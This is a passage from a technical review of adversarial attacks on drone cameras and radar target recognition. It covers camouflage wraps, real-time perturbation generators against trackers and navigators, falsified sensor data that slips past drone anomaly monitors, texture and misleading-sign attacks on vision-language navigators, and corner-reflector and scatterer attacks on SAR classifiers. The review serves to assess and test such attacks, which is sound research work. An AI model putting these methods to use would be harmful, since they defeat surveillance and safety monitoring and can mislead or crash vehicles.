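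The two sets of photographs were also taken about a week apart, with different light and camera positions, which could have shifted the results either way. The evening test shows how much such differences can matter. In 200 pictures taken towards dusk, Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car only 0.5 per cent of the time, and SSD never missed it. Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera loses the pattern's fine detail. That may be true, but both detectors had missed even the bare car about 14 per cent of the time by day, so the evening pictures must also have been easier for some other reason. The test included no pictures of the bare car at dusk for comparison.

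### Snowboards and mobile phones

Di and colleagues also took 26 pictures of the wrapped car with a small drone. From above, YOLOv5 labelled the car "snowboard", Faster R-CNN labelled it "bottle", and YOLOv9 and DETR labelled it "cell phone". The researchers conclude that the camouflage is especially effective from overhead, where the camera captures mainly the patterned roof and little of the wheels and other bare parts.

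The explanation is plausible and agrees with Liang and colleagues' simulation. But the team gives only examples from the 26 pictures, with no miss rate, and describes no drone pictures of the bare car. YOLOv3 already had trouble with a bare car seen from high up in Liang and colleagues' simulation, and Hartnett and colleagues found a detector trained only on ordinary photographs useless on overhead images. Such a detector might mistake even a bare car for a mobile phone, since both are smooth rectangles with a dark glass panel.

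A drone operator would also be unlikely to choose that detector. Software trained for aerial surveys typically has a short list of categories, such as cars, lorries and buses, so it cannot label something a "snowboard". It has also been trained on images of roofs from above. The drone pictures are a good reason to run a proper overhead test, but they are weak evidence of how it would turn out.

A second full-size test suggests that a wrap designed for the car it covers can do better. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a wrap to fool self-driving systems that combine images from several cameras into a map of the surroundings. They targeted this internal map rather than the final detection score because many systems build one. They computed the texture for an Audi, applied it to a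 full-size one, and collected 150 samples each of the car bare, in their wrap and in a rival wrap. On models they had not used in the design, their wrap eliminated an average of 51.18 per cent of the detections made with the bare car.

That is much more than the Peugeot wrap achieved, but the two results are not directly comparable. Lyu and colleagues' systems had to locate the car accurately in three dimensions, so a detection could count as lost just because its box was in the wrong place. The result weakens the idea that full-size wraps always lose most of their effect, but the cameras were at driving height, so it does not show what a drone would detect.

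### A test that would settle it

A fair test would use the car the designers computed the texture for, and compare it bare, in a plain matt film, in a random pattern with the same colours, and in the optimised wrap. Parking four identical cars together would avoid the week's delay, and swapping their places would even out differences in light and background. A drone would fly full circles around them at several heights, with views ranging from low and oblique to directly overhead.

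The choice of detectors matters just as much. One should be the model used in the design, to show whether the print works at all. Others should come from people with no part in the design, who trained them on real overhead images. At least one should be a large general-purpose model, since those resisted best in simulation. All of them should first find the bare car reliably from every position in the test. (Whether a detector retrained on pictures of the wrap would recover is a separate matter.)

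The results should show the miss rate at each angle and the share of complete circles in which the detector never found the car. The test would also need more photographs than the Peugeot study, in which Di and colleagues had 394 in total, all of one car. If a random wrap raised the miss rate to 10 per cent and the optimised one raised it to 17, the standard formula gives about 370 independent photographs of each wrap for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

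Whole-car camouflage would be a real problem for drone surveillance if the optimised wrap clearly outperformed the random one from overhead, against detectors that other people had trained on aerial images. If it did so only against the detector used in its design, it would be a problem mainly for operators who use publicly available models unchanged. The Peugeot results make the second outcome look more likely for now, but that test had too many limitations to rule out the first.

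## Whether an attacker can alter what a drone sees in flight

A pattern added to the video after capture doesn't have to be printed, and it reaches the recognition software at full resolution however high the drone flies. The attacker can also compute a new pattern for each frame, and such patterns are far stronger than one that has to work in every scene. But the attacker needs access to the drone's image data during the flight. Hanfeld and colleagues think most real attackers can't get that access, which is one reason they print their patches.

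Researchers have largely solved the problem of speed, but they have done much less to show that an attacker with this access would need to alter images at all.

### One pass instead of hundreds

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. Designers of printed patterns use a much slower method, which repeatedly runs the detector and slightly adjusts the pattern. In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022), replacing a detector's boxes with a false one took 500 rounds per image. Even 20 rounds took about a second. In that time, a drone flying at 5 metres per second moves 5 metres and its camera records 30 new frames.

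A generator avoids the delay by doing the slow work in advance. It is a second neural network, G, which takes an image and outputs a perturbation, a faint pattern to add to that image. The two approaches minimise different things:

iterative method, for each image x: min over w of L(x + w)

generator, once for all images: min over θ of E[ L(x + G(x; θ)) ]

Here w is the perturbation, L is the attacker's loss, θ is the set of generator weights and E is the average over the training images. In flight the weights stay fixed, and G turns each frame into a perturbation in one pass. This perturbation cannot be better than the best one an unlimited search on the same frame would find, but G produces it in time to use it.

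### False boxes for a drone that follows a car

Yoon and colleagues attacked vehicles that follow an object by steering towards YOLOv5's most confident box. The attack software sits between the camera and the detector, and it handles each frame in four steps:

1. It updates an estimate of the vehicle's state. One image does not show how fast a drone is moving, so a network combines the new image with a memory of earlier images and earlier false boxes. The researchers trained this network to predict the next image.
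2. Another network chooses the position, width and height of a false box. It learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward, such as the drone's final distance from its target.
3. The generator computes a perturbation meant to remove every real box and leave one at the chosen place. The software multiplies it by 0.05 to keep it faint.
4. A switch decides whether to use it. Two networks predict the generator's loss, one from the vehicle's state alone and one from the state and the chosen box. If the average box would give a loss of 0.5 but this one should give 0.3, the software attacks. If this box looks harder than average to fake, it leaves the frame alone. (The paper's pseudocode prints this rule the wrong way round.)

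The team trained the software in four simulated settings, with five runs of 200 episodes in each. The table gives the percentage of the last ten episodes of each run that ended in a collision. The three generator columns add one component at a time.

| Task | No attack | Iterative, 20 rounds | Generator | Plus state estimate | Plus switch | Frames attacked with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
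| Drone approaching a car | 0 | 0 | 74 | 76 | 52 | 55 |
| Drone among cars and lorries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 20 | 43 |
| Car following a car | 0 | 30 | 66 | 74 | 76 | 73 |
| Car following a car in traffic | 6 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

In the first task, the software earned its reward for distance from the target, not for collisions. The drone normally stopped 15.7 metres from the car, but under the attack with the state estimate it ended up 29.7 metres away on average. In traffic, the software also earned a reward for making the car fall more than 50 metres behind, so the low collision rates there do not mean that the attack failed.

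Most of the effect comes from the generator. In the first three tasks, it beat the iterative method even though that method's perturbations had a scale factor 16 times as large, which is good evidence that speed matters. In the traffic task, the iterative method was limited to the same small scale factor as the generator, and Yoon and colleagues report that it matched the generator once they allowed it a factor above 0.2.

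The other two components have weaker support. Adding the state estimate raised the average final reward in only two of the four tasks. The switch reduced the number of altered frames, but in both car-following tasks it attacked more often when the generator was doing badly, the opposite of what its designers intended. They did not compare it with a switch that attacked just as often but at random times.

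They then tried the method on a real DJI Tello as it followed a bottle around an office. The attack software kept learning during the test, and after ten minutes the drone crashed. The drone sent its images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer for processing. The experiment shows that the method can work on live video with a desktop's computing power, but not that an attacker could get into the video stream or run the software on board.

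The crash is also weak evidence that the software had learned to steer the drone. Reinforcement learning starts with more or less random attempts, and a drone receiving erratic boxes in a furnished room may well hit something. Yoon and colleagues report one crash and no comparison flight with random boxes. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 per cent.

### Making a tracker lose its target

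*Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that a generator can run on the kind of computer a drone carries. The generator handled 72 frames per second on a compact Nvidia processor.

Part of the saving comes from altering only the tracker's search area, cropped from the frame. The software shrinks this crop, which throws away fine detail, and a generator then enlarges it again and fills in detail that misleads the tracker. The number of times it halves the crop depends on Q, the share of the whole frame that the search area covers:

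halvings = √(255 × Q), rounded down

A search area that covers 2 per cent of the frame gives √5.1, or 2.26, so the software halves the crop's width twice, to a quarter of the original. A smaller search area loses less detail, which helps keep the change hard to see. During training, the loss fell when the tracker's confidence moved from the target to the background, and when the box shrank or drifted. It rose when the altered image differed more from the original.

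Fu and colleagues tested the attack on seven trackers, using three collections of drone video. They had trained the generator against one of the trackers, SiamRPN++, whose precision score fell the least, by 33 per cent. SiamCAR's fell by 62 per cent. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target tracker's internals, although all seven trackers share the same basic design.

In the study's control test, shrinking and enlarging the crop in the ordinary way lowered one tracker's precision only from 0.710 to 0.694, while the full attack lowered it to 0.422. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the generated detail rather than the blur.

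In three real-world tests, the tracker soon lost its target. The team measured the boxes and not the drone's flight, however.

### Errors without a direction

Some drones steer by camera without following a target. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) describes DroNet, a small neural network built for this purpose. It estimates from each image the probability of a collision, which sets the drone's forward speed, and a steering direction, which sets how fast the drone turns.

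Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked both outputs in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Marcello (2025) summarises their results in slides with the same title. The faster of their two methods takes about 0.105 seconds per image. It finds the pixels that most influence the outputs and changes each by a small fixed amount. The slower method takes 7.42 seconds and searches for the smallest change to the image that moves the outputs by at least a chosen amount. Even the faster method could not keep up with 30 frames per second on the workstation they used.

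The slower method succeeded on every image when the required change in the outputs was 0.1, and on 89.15 per cent when it was 1.0. For the larger change, the perturbation's overall magnitude averaged a quarter of the image's. Tian and colleagues describe the alterations as imperceptible, which is hard to believe at that size.

Neither method controls the direction of the error. The slower one is nominally targeted, but its target specifies only the size of the error. If a drone is drifting towards a wall on its right and the network is steering left too weakly, an error that strengthens the left turn helps the drone. Hanfeld and colleagues object that an untargeted attack might even improve the network's performance.

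The faster method also tends to increase the sum of the two outputs. A falsely high collision probability makes the drone slow down or stop, which could ruin a delivery but is much safer than ignoring a wall. DroNet's controller also smooths the outputs over time, so an error to the left in one frame and an error to the right in the next largely cancel out. To cause a crash, an attacker would usually need errors in the same harmful direction over many frames. Tian and colleagues used stored images, so their experiments do not show where a drone would have gone.

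### Falsifying the other sensors too

Satellite positioning and motion sensors can reveal that altered images have pushed a drone off course, and many drones run a monitor that checks whether these sensors disagree with the camera.

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) worked out how to remove the disagreement in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Their simulated drone followed a ground vehicle carrying a square printed marker, or landed on it. The attack software keeps a running estimate, s, of how far it has moved the drone from its proper state, including its position, speed and tilt. At each step it computes

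next s = f(x, u) − f(x − s, u)

where x is the drone's estimated true state, u is the current set of motor commands, and f is a model of flight that predicts the next state. The deviation therefore grows only as fast as a real drone could drift. The software corrects the sensor readings to match a drone at x − s, then redraws the marker where that drone's camera would see it. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre marker is 100 pixels wide from 5 metres away and 125 from 4 metres. If the attack has brought the drone down from 5 metres to 4, the software draws the marker at 100.

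The researchers tested two monitors, one statistical and one based on a neural network, each with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. When they falsified both the images and the sensor readings, the drone strayed up to 3 metres when following the vehicle and 1 metre when landing, and the alarm rate stayed at about 1 per cent. When they falsified only the images, a deviation of 0.4 metres set off the statistical monitor 79 per cent of the time in one task and 65 per cent in the other.

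The attack has to start with a small deviation to avoid detection. When the initial deviation was 0.1, the monitors detected the attack between 26 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the monitor. Smaller initial deviations went undetected but took longer to have an effect.

These results come from a simulator and assume that the attacker has access to live images, sensor readings, motor commands and an accurate model of the drone. The software only moves and resizes the marker in a prepared background picture, without using an adversarial pattern. The study is good evidence that consistent false data can defeat a monitor, but an attacker who can supply such data does not need to exploit a neural network's weaknesses.

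### Navigating by map and by instruction

Two newer navigation methods give images more influence over where a drone goes. One matches the drone's view against stored pictures with known locations, which works without satellite navigation. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) attacks systems that compress each picture into a short code to speed up this search. These systems split a description of the image into eight parts and replace each part with the nearest of 256 stored examples. A faint perturbation can push a part just past the boundary between two examples, which changes the code and therefore which stored picture matches.

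On a large set of street photographs, the attack reduced the share of images whose best match was within 25 metres of the right place from 85.2 to 47.1 per cent for 32-bit codes. (The paper's text gives 36.9, but that figure belongs to shorter codes.) The researchers also tested the attack on a ground robot and a drone, and report larger position errors. They computed the perturbations beforehand and loaded them onto the vehicle's onboard computer, so the test assumed that the attacker already had access to it.

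The other approach uses a vision-language model, which can follow an instruction such as "fly past the fountain and stop at the red building". In *AdvNav*, Li and Jiang (2026) attacked two such navigators without knowing their internals. They overlaid a smooth texture resembling fog or dust on the lens, ran the navigator, and kept the variations that sent it furthest off course. The attack made the older navigator fail on 49.70 per cent of the instructions it had completed with clear images. For the other, built on large language models, the figures were 65.96 and 87.30 per cent, depending on the model.

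The same texture covers every frame, so the attack needs no fast computation in flight. But finding the texture requires repeated trial runs and a record of how likely the navigator was to choose each action. The tests took place in simulated indoor scenes where the navigator jumps between fixed viewpoints, conditions very different from outdoor drone flight.

### Simpler options for the same attacker

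Sceptics can reply that anyone with this much access would do something easier. Khazraei and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on a drone's data link injected control commands, and such an attacker could send the drone elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' attack alters an image crop that exists only inside the tracking software, where an intruder could probably rewrite the tracker's box directly. Li and Shang's attacker can already run software on the vehicle, and so could change its estimated position.

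An attacker without access also has easier options. *Skypart* (2026), a study of matching drone images to satellite maps, describes jamming and faking satellite-navigation signals as routine in contested airspace. A readable sign may be enough against vision-language models. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues report in *CHAI* (2025) that misleading signs in the scene could hijack models that chose emergency landing sites or tracked objects from the air.

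This reply is convincing for a drone that processes its own images, because an intruder who can change them on board can usually change much else. It is less convincing if the images pass through a system that cannot control the flight. Hartnett and colleagues made a similar exception for images that one service collects and another analyses. An altered image may also be harder to trace than a forged command, since investigators would find what looked like a mistake by the navigation program.

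### Images processed elsewhere

The computing demands of large vision-language models give drone designers a reason to send images to remote servers. According to *CoDrone* (2025), even a relatively small model, with 7 billion weights, is a considerable burden for a nearby server, so the system runs its model in the cloud. In the flight tests of *AirNav* (2026), a Tello drone sent its images through a laptop to a remote server, where a model chose the actions the drone then carried out.

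In *Fly0* (2026), the drone sends compressed images to a server, which returns the target's position in the image. This happens only once every one or two seconds, so an attack that takes a second per image is nearly fast enough, though it would be far too slow for video at 30 frames per second. A false target could send the drone to the wrong place, but the drone should still avoid obstacles on the way because it maps them on board with a laser sensor ten times a second.

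The same connection often carries images from the drone and commands back to it, as in AirNav. An attacker who can change both has little reason to alter the images. Image attacks are therefore useful mainly against drones whose commands are better protected than their images, and these research prototypes do not show how common such drones are in service.

Sending images off the drone for processing may also be temporary. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) runs a vision-language navigator on board a DJI M30T, a commercial drone. The navigator followed the instruction to the right landmark in 48 of 100 outdoor trials. That is too unreliable for most work, but the trials show that the model no longer has to run on the ground.

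### Evidence from drones in service

Manufacturers and operators could settle part of the dispute by publishing how many of their drones act on decisions made by a computer elsewhere, and whether that computer can verify that an image is unchanged. If nearly all drones either process their images on board or send them to a computer that verifies them, there are few plausible opportunities for this attack.

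Flight records could show whether anyone has tried to alter a drone's images in flight. A drone can store its original images, and its operator can later compare them with those the server received. Compression and lost data also cause differences, so investigators would have to run the recognition model on both versions and look for small changes that consistently produced the same error in the attacker's favor.

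A fair flight test would give several teams the same permitted access to an ordinary commercial drone, with its usual monitors running and a pilot watching. One team would use optimised perturbations, and the others would use random noise of the same strength, a frozen picture or, if their access allowed it, false commands. The organisers would record how often the drone went where the team wanted and how long the pilot or monitor took to detect the interference. If a frozen picture succeeded in 50 per cent of flights and optimised images in 70 per cent, the test would need about 90 flights of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

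## Whether objects on the ground can mislead radar recognition

An object with a printed pattern that fools a drone's camera may still be recognized in a radar image. Radar works at night and through cloud and smoke. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that one company, ICEYE, was operating 48 radar satellites in June 2025. People find radar images hard to read, so anyone searching a large number of them relies on recognition software.

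Researchers have worked out how someone might fool radar recognition software with pieces of metal on or around a vehicle. Some of their tests succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, but all the tests were simulations, and it is disputed whether these leave out something important.

### How radar builds a picture from echoes

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses as an aircraft or satellite flies past a scene, and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to the object. Two objects 30 centimetres apart along the line of sight return echoes two billionths of a second apart, and to separate them, the pulse has to cover a wide band of frequencies. The smallest separation the radar can resolve along the line of sight is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. Lemeire and colleagues simulate a bandwidth of 591 megahertz, which gives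 a resolution of about 25 centimetres.

Separating objects across the line of sight is harder. At a distance of 4.5 kilometres, an ordinary radar would need an antenna about 460 metres long to distinguish two objects 30 centimetres apart. SAR can do this with a small antenna by combining echoes received at many points along its path. As the radar moves, its distance to each object changes in a slightly different way, and so does the phase of the echo (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). For each position on the ground, a computer calculates how the phase of an echo from there would have changed, corrects for that change and adds up the echoes. Those from that position reinforce one another, and the rest mostly cancel out.

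*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes an airborne radar that viewed each target through an angle of about 3 degrees, which requires a flight path of about 230 metres from 4.5 kilometres away. A radar twice as far away can get an equally sharp picture by flying a path twice as long, so height does not protect the recognition software from objects on the ground the way it protects against a printed patch.

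### Why a vehicle appears as a few bright points

The radar waves in these studies are about 3.1 centimetres long, some 60,000 times the wavelength of green light. Ordinary paint or ink is far too thin to affect them, so a patterned roof reflects radar the same way as a plain one. Some coatings absorb radio waves, but that depends on their material and thickness, not their colour.

Shape matters much more. At this wavelength a steel panel acts as a mirror and reflects the wave away from the radar unless it faces the radar almost squarely. A flat panel one metre wide returns a strong echo only when it is within about a degree of facing the radar directly. Edges, and corners where surfaces meet, also return echoes. A tank therefore appears as a handful of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the radar's waves did not reach. When the radar views the tank from another angle, some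 points vanish and others appear, so the same tank can look quite different.

Three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, behave differently. A wave bounces off each plate in turn and goes back the way it came. This corner reflector returns a strong echo over a range of about 90 degrees and needs no power. Engineers measure the strength of an echo by the radar cross-section, the area that would produce the same echo if it scattered all the power it intercepted evenly in every direction. For a reflector with triangular plates, textbooks give the largest value as

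σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges along which the plates meet and λ is the wavelength. With a = 0.3 metres and λ = 0.0312 metres, σ is about 35 square metres, the same as for a metal ball 6.7 metres across. Doubling the size of the reflector makes the echo 16 times as strong. (Lemeire and colleagues draw their reflector with square plates, which return nine times as much as triangular ones with the same edge length.)

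An attacker can cheaply add a bright point to a radar image. This works even if the radar cannot resolve any detail on the object producing the point, whereas a printed patch works only if the camera can resolve its pattern.

### The MSTAR vehicles

Most of this research uses one set of radar images, MSTAR, which DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory produced in the 1990s. It shows ten types of military vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. An aircraft imaged each vehicle from all sides, at intervals of roughly one degree.

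The standard test is easy because the test images closely resemble the training images. The software learns from 2,747 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and researchers test it on 2,425 taken at 15 degrees. All the images of one type show the same scene, so a network can learn the particular vehicle and the ground it stood on. The eight networks that Peng and colleagues trained named between 96 and 98 per cent of the test vehicles correctly, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the software would recognise another tank of the same type in a different field.

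The task also differs from those in the camera studies because each image has one vehicle in the middle and the software only has to name it. An attack succeeds if, for example, the software labels a tank a lorry. The attacks don't hide the vehicle, and the added bright points could make the tank easier for other software to detect.

### Replacing pixels with scatterers

Early attacks on radar recognition used methods developed for photographs to make faint changes to every pixel. An attacker cannot print such changes, because each pixel in a radar image sums echoes from several seconds of flight. A single object on the ground also produces a blurred spot surrounded by fainter side lobes, so an attacker cannot brighten one pixel without changing the pixels around it.

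Even when an attacker can make faint changes to an image, simple filtering can remove most of their effect. In Peng and colleagues' tests, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a network, succeeded on 96.1 per cent of images. It succeeded on 4.4 per cent after a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it.

Peng and colleagues instead optimised a few imaginary objects, or scatterers, in an attack they call SMGAA. They describe each scatterer with a standard formula for the echo it returns at frequency f and viewing angle φ:

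E(f, φ) = A × (jf/f₀)^α × e^(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c) × sinc(2πfL sin(φ − φ₀)/c) × e^(−2πfγ sin φ)

A is the strength of the scatterer, x and y give its position, and f₀ is the radar's central frequency. j is the square root of −1, which lets one number hold both the strength and the phase of a wave. The first exponential gives the wave's phase after the trip to the scatterer and back. The sinc term, where sinc(u) means sin(u)/u, describes an object of length L that faces in direction φ₀, and makes a long object reflect strongly only when the radar is almost square to it. For a compact object such as a corner reflector, L is zero and the term equals 1. The exponent α depends on the object's shape, and γ allows for a slight change with angle. Neither α nor γ made much difference to the attack.

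For each image, the program works as follows:

1. It creates 100 candidate sets of one, two or three scatterers, with random types and strengths, and places them at random on the vehicle or in its shadow.
2. It uses the formula to calculate the echoes over the radar's whole range of frequencies and angles, and turns them into a picture with a Fourier transform, as a real SAR system would.
3. It adds that picture to the stored image of the vehicle and runs the recognition network.
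4. It works out how a slight change in each scatterer's position, strength, length and direction would affect the network's loss. The loss here is the one the network learned to lower, so the attacker wants to raise it.
5. It moves every setting a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step turns out to lower the loss, the program still keeps it about half the time, which helps it escape from dead ends.
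6. It stops after 90 rounds, or earlier if the network's confidence in the right answer has dropped below 10 per cent.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images that all eight networks had classified correctly. One scatterer made the networks misclassify the vehicle in 53.7 per cent of cases on average, two in 77.1 per cent and three in 87.2 per cent. Filtering also weakened the effect less. With one scatterer, a median filter reduced the error rate from 53.7 to 40.1 per cent.

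Achieving these rates requires full knowledge of the network. When the researchers computed three scatterers for one network and tried them on the others, the average success rate was only 25.7 per cent. They also designed each set for a single image, with the radar in a known position.

The type of object mattered too. In a smaller test, long scatterers succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time, 35.1 percentage points more often than compact ones. Corner reflectors, the easiest objects to obtain, are compact scatterers.

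The simulation adds the brightness of the scatterers to the brightness of the vehicle, which is questionable. Peng and colleagues justify this step by saying that a Fourier transform is linear, but that justifies adding waves, which have a phase, and not brightness. If the vehicle and the scatterer each produce an echo of strength 0.5 in the same pixel, the real total can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on their phases, but the program always makes it 1. Moving the scatterer 8 millimetres towards the radar is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. The error affects only pixels where both echoes are strong, but the best positions for scatterers include the sides of the vehicle.

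### Scatterers in the shadow

Many of SMGAA's scatterers could not work where the program put them. Peng and colleagues found that the networks were most sensitive to changes in the shadow and along the sides of the vehicle. But a shadow is dark because radar waves do not reach it, so an object there would return almost no echo.

In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) therefore required every scatterer to be on the vehicle. They point out that the shadow also moves when the radar's viewing angle changes, whereas an object fixed to the vehicle stays in place and travels with it.

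They added a position score to the quantity that the program maximises. The score is at its maximum everywhere on the vehicle and falls steeply outside it. While a scatterer is on the vehicle, the program therefore adjusts its position only to fool the network. If a step carries the scatterer off the edge, the score drops and the program moves it back.

In simulated attacks on nine networks, this method did much better than SMGAA under the same rule. But the comparison favours the new method, because Ye and colleagues deleted any SMGAA scatterer that was not on the vehicle. In their illustrated example, SMGAA had put its scatterers in the shadow. The result is better evidence that SMGAA's reported success rates depend on impossible positions than that the new attack would work outside simulation. They tested 100 images, each from one known direction, and left moving vehicles and unknown directions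 for future work.

### Reflectors for an unknown direction

Someone hiding a vehicle seldom knows where the radar will be. Lemeire and colleagues therefore computed one arrangement of corner reflectors for a range of directions, much as designers of printed patterns average over many views. With four reflectors, each faces a different quarter of the horizon, so the radar can always see at least one. As the radar flies around them, the bright point from one reflector fades and the next reflector's appears.

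Their simulated reflector is more realistic than a point with an adjustable strength. For each direction, the program adds up the echoes from fifteen possible paths: three with a single bounce off one plate, six with two bounces and six with three. It then processes the total the way a real SAR system would. Four reflectors have only 13 settings: two coordinates and a tilt for each, plus one compass direction that determines the other three. A genetic algorithm searches for the best combination by keeping good candidates, mixing them and changing them at random.

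The table gives the share of initially correct classifications that became wrong when the reflectors were added, averaged over the ten vehicles. The attacker knew the network, AConvNet, which was designed for radar images.

| Reflectors | Radar's direction | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, random positions and tilts | Unknown | 7.4% |
| Three, computed | Unknown | 40.7% |
| Four, computed | Unknown | 69.1% |
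| Eight, computed | Unknown | 82.2% |
| One, computed | Known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One, computed | Known exactly | 99.2% |

The last figure, which corresponds to the situation that earlier studies assumed, is an upper limit because it comes from images that the program had also used to compute the positions. An attacker who doesn't know the direction can recover most of the lost effect by adding reflectors, although eight pieces of metal on a vehicle would be easy to see from the ground.

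The gap between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent is much wider than in most tests of printed patterns, where a random or plain sheet often achieved half the effect. Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the positions of the bright points matter, not just their presence. That is probably right, but the control was weak because the random reflectors could be anywhere in the scene, and some pointed too high or too low to return much signal. Peng and colleagues had found that scatterers that started in the background worked less than half as often as those that started on the vehicle or in its shadow. A fairer control would put well-aimed reflectors at random places on the vehicle.

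The reflector arrangements also fooled networks they were not designed for. Those designed for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 per cent of the time. Arrangements designed for some other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool. But all these networks had trained on MSTAR, and the test included some of their training images. Each arrangement was also designed for one vehicle in one scene, so the experiment does not show whether it would work on another tank of the same type.

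Lemeire and colleagues partly assumed how bright the reflectors would appear. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so the researchers set the peak of a 30-centimetre reflector at half the vehicles' average peak. If a real reflector of that size were brighter or dimmer, the attacker would need a different size and perhaps different positions.

Repeated passes would also make the attack harder. If results from different directions were independent, four reflectors with a success rate of 69.1 per cent would fool the network on three passes in a row only about a third of the time. The attack also does not control which wrong label the network gives, so the same parked vehicle might be labelled a lorry from the north and a bulldozer from the east. An operator who compared the passes would then have good reason to look more closely.

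### Changing what the vehicle reflects

Adding bright points is one option, and making the vehicle's own echoes weaker is another. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, started with three-dimensional computer models of vehicles, each made of thousands of small surfaces, and a program called RaySAR that traces radar waves as they bounce between them. For each surface, they replaced part of its reflectivity with that of the surrounding ground:

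new reflectivity = (1 − m) × vehicle's reflectivity + m × ground's reflectivity

If a steel surface has a value of 0.8, the ground has a value of 0.2, and m is 0.5, the surface's new value is 0.5. RaySAR cannot calculate slopes, so the researchers changed the surfaces slightly, ran the simulation again and measured the change in the loss. To save time, they changed a twentieth of the surfaces at once.

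The test used 36 images of each of six vehicles, one for every 10 degrees around the circle. Before the changes, the ResNet50 network identified the vehicle correctly in every image. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Vehicle | Random changes | Optimised changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 (self-propelled gun) | 88.89% | 2.78% |
| BRDM-2 (scout car) | 100% | 0% |
| T72 (tank) | 100% | 16.67% |
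| ZIL131 (lorry) | 100% | 13.89% |
| ZSU-23-4 (anti-aircraft gun) | 100% | 80.56% |
| BTR-60 (troop carrier) | 100% | 100% |

The attack nearly always worked on some vehicles but never on the BTR-60, and Cui and colleagues attributed this failure to the vehicle's distinctive outline. For the T72, success also depended on direction. The success rate, averaged over ten networks, was 84.17 per cent in the most favourable 60-degree sector and 48.00 per cent in the least favourable.

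This comes closer to hiding a vehicle than extra reflectors do, because it makes the vehicle look more like the ground. But it is also the furthest from a real object. The researchers trained and tested the networks only on simulated images. Building such a vehicle would require covering it with materials whose reflectivity varied from one small surface to the next, and they name no such materials. RaySAR's reflection formulas come from optics and only approximate how radio waves behave.

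Other groups have proposed surfaces that change while the radar is imaging them. A metasurface is a thin sheet of small, electronically adjustable elements, and a phase-switched screen rapidly alters the phase of the waves it reflects. With the right timing, such a screen can make an echo appear somewhere else in the image. According to Lemeire and colleagues, this technology is still developing, and attacks using it exist only in simulation. Unlike a corner reflector, which is passive, a screen also has to respond to the radar's signal.

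### Without the defender's radar images

All the attacks on MSTAR give the attacker a great advantage, because the attacker's and defender's networks are trained on the same images. An army is unlikely to publish the radar images used to train its recognition software. More realistically, attackers would know their own vehicles well and could simulate how they would appear on radar. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested attacks developed with simulated images alone in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*.

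The experiments used SAMPLE, a collection of 1,345 pairs of images, each pairing a real radar image of a vehicle with a simulated one from the same direction. The attacker's network learned from the simulated images and the defender's networks from the real ones. The two kinds of image differ enough that a ResNet-18 network that correctly identified over 99.9 per cent of the simulated vehicles identified only 66.47 per cent of the real ones.

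The researchers began with faint changes to every pixel. A standard method fooled eleven other networks 51.87 per cent of the time on average when the attacker's network was trained on real images, and 24.97 per cent of the time when it was trained on simulated ones.

They then adapted the attacker's network without using any real images. They added random noise to the simulated images as a rough substitute for the difference between simulation and reality, and trained the network so that the slopes the attack relies on pointed in similar directions for an image's clean and noisy versions. They also adjusted some of the network's internal settings, checking that its slopes stayed close to those of the original network so that it would keep what it had learned about the vehicles. These changes raised the pixel attack's success rate from 24.97 to 47.36 per cent.

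The stand-in network that recognised real vehicles most accurately produced weaker attacks than a less accurate one. Ordinary training with noisy images raised the network's accuracy on real images to 90.91 per cent, but attacks made with it succeeded only 17.56 per cent of the time. The full adaptation cut accuracy to 46.82 per cent and made the attacks much stronger.

The pixel attacks still require access to the defender's data, so the scatterer test matters more here. The researchers used SMGAA to compute three scatterers from each of 100 simulated images, then added them digitally to the matching real images. The table gives the percentage of images that each of the defender's four networks misclassified.

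| Attacker's network | AConvNet | ShuffleNetV2 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31 | 28 | 21 | 25 | 26.25 |
| Adapted | 40 | 35 | 28 | 38 | 35.25 |

All four networks did worse against the adapted version, so the improvement is probably real, though all four results come from the same 100 images. There was no test with three scatterers at random positions, which would show how much of the 35.25 per cent depends on the computation.

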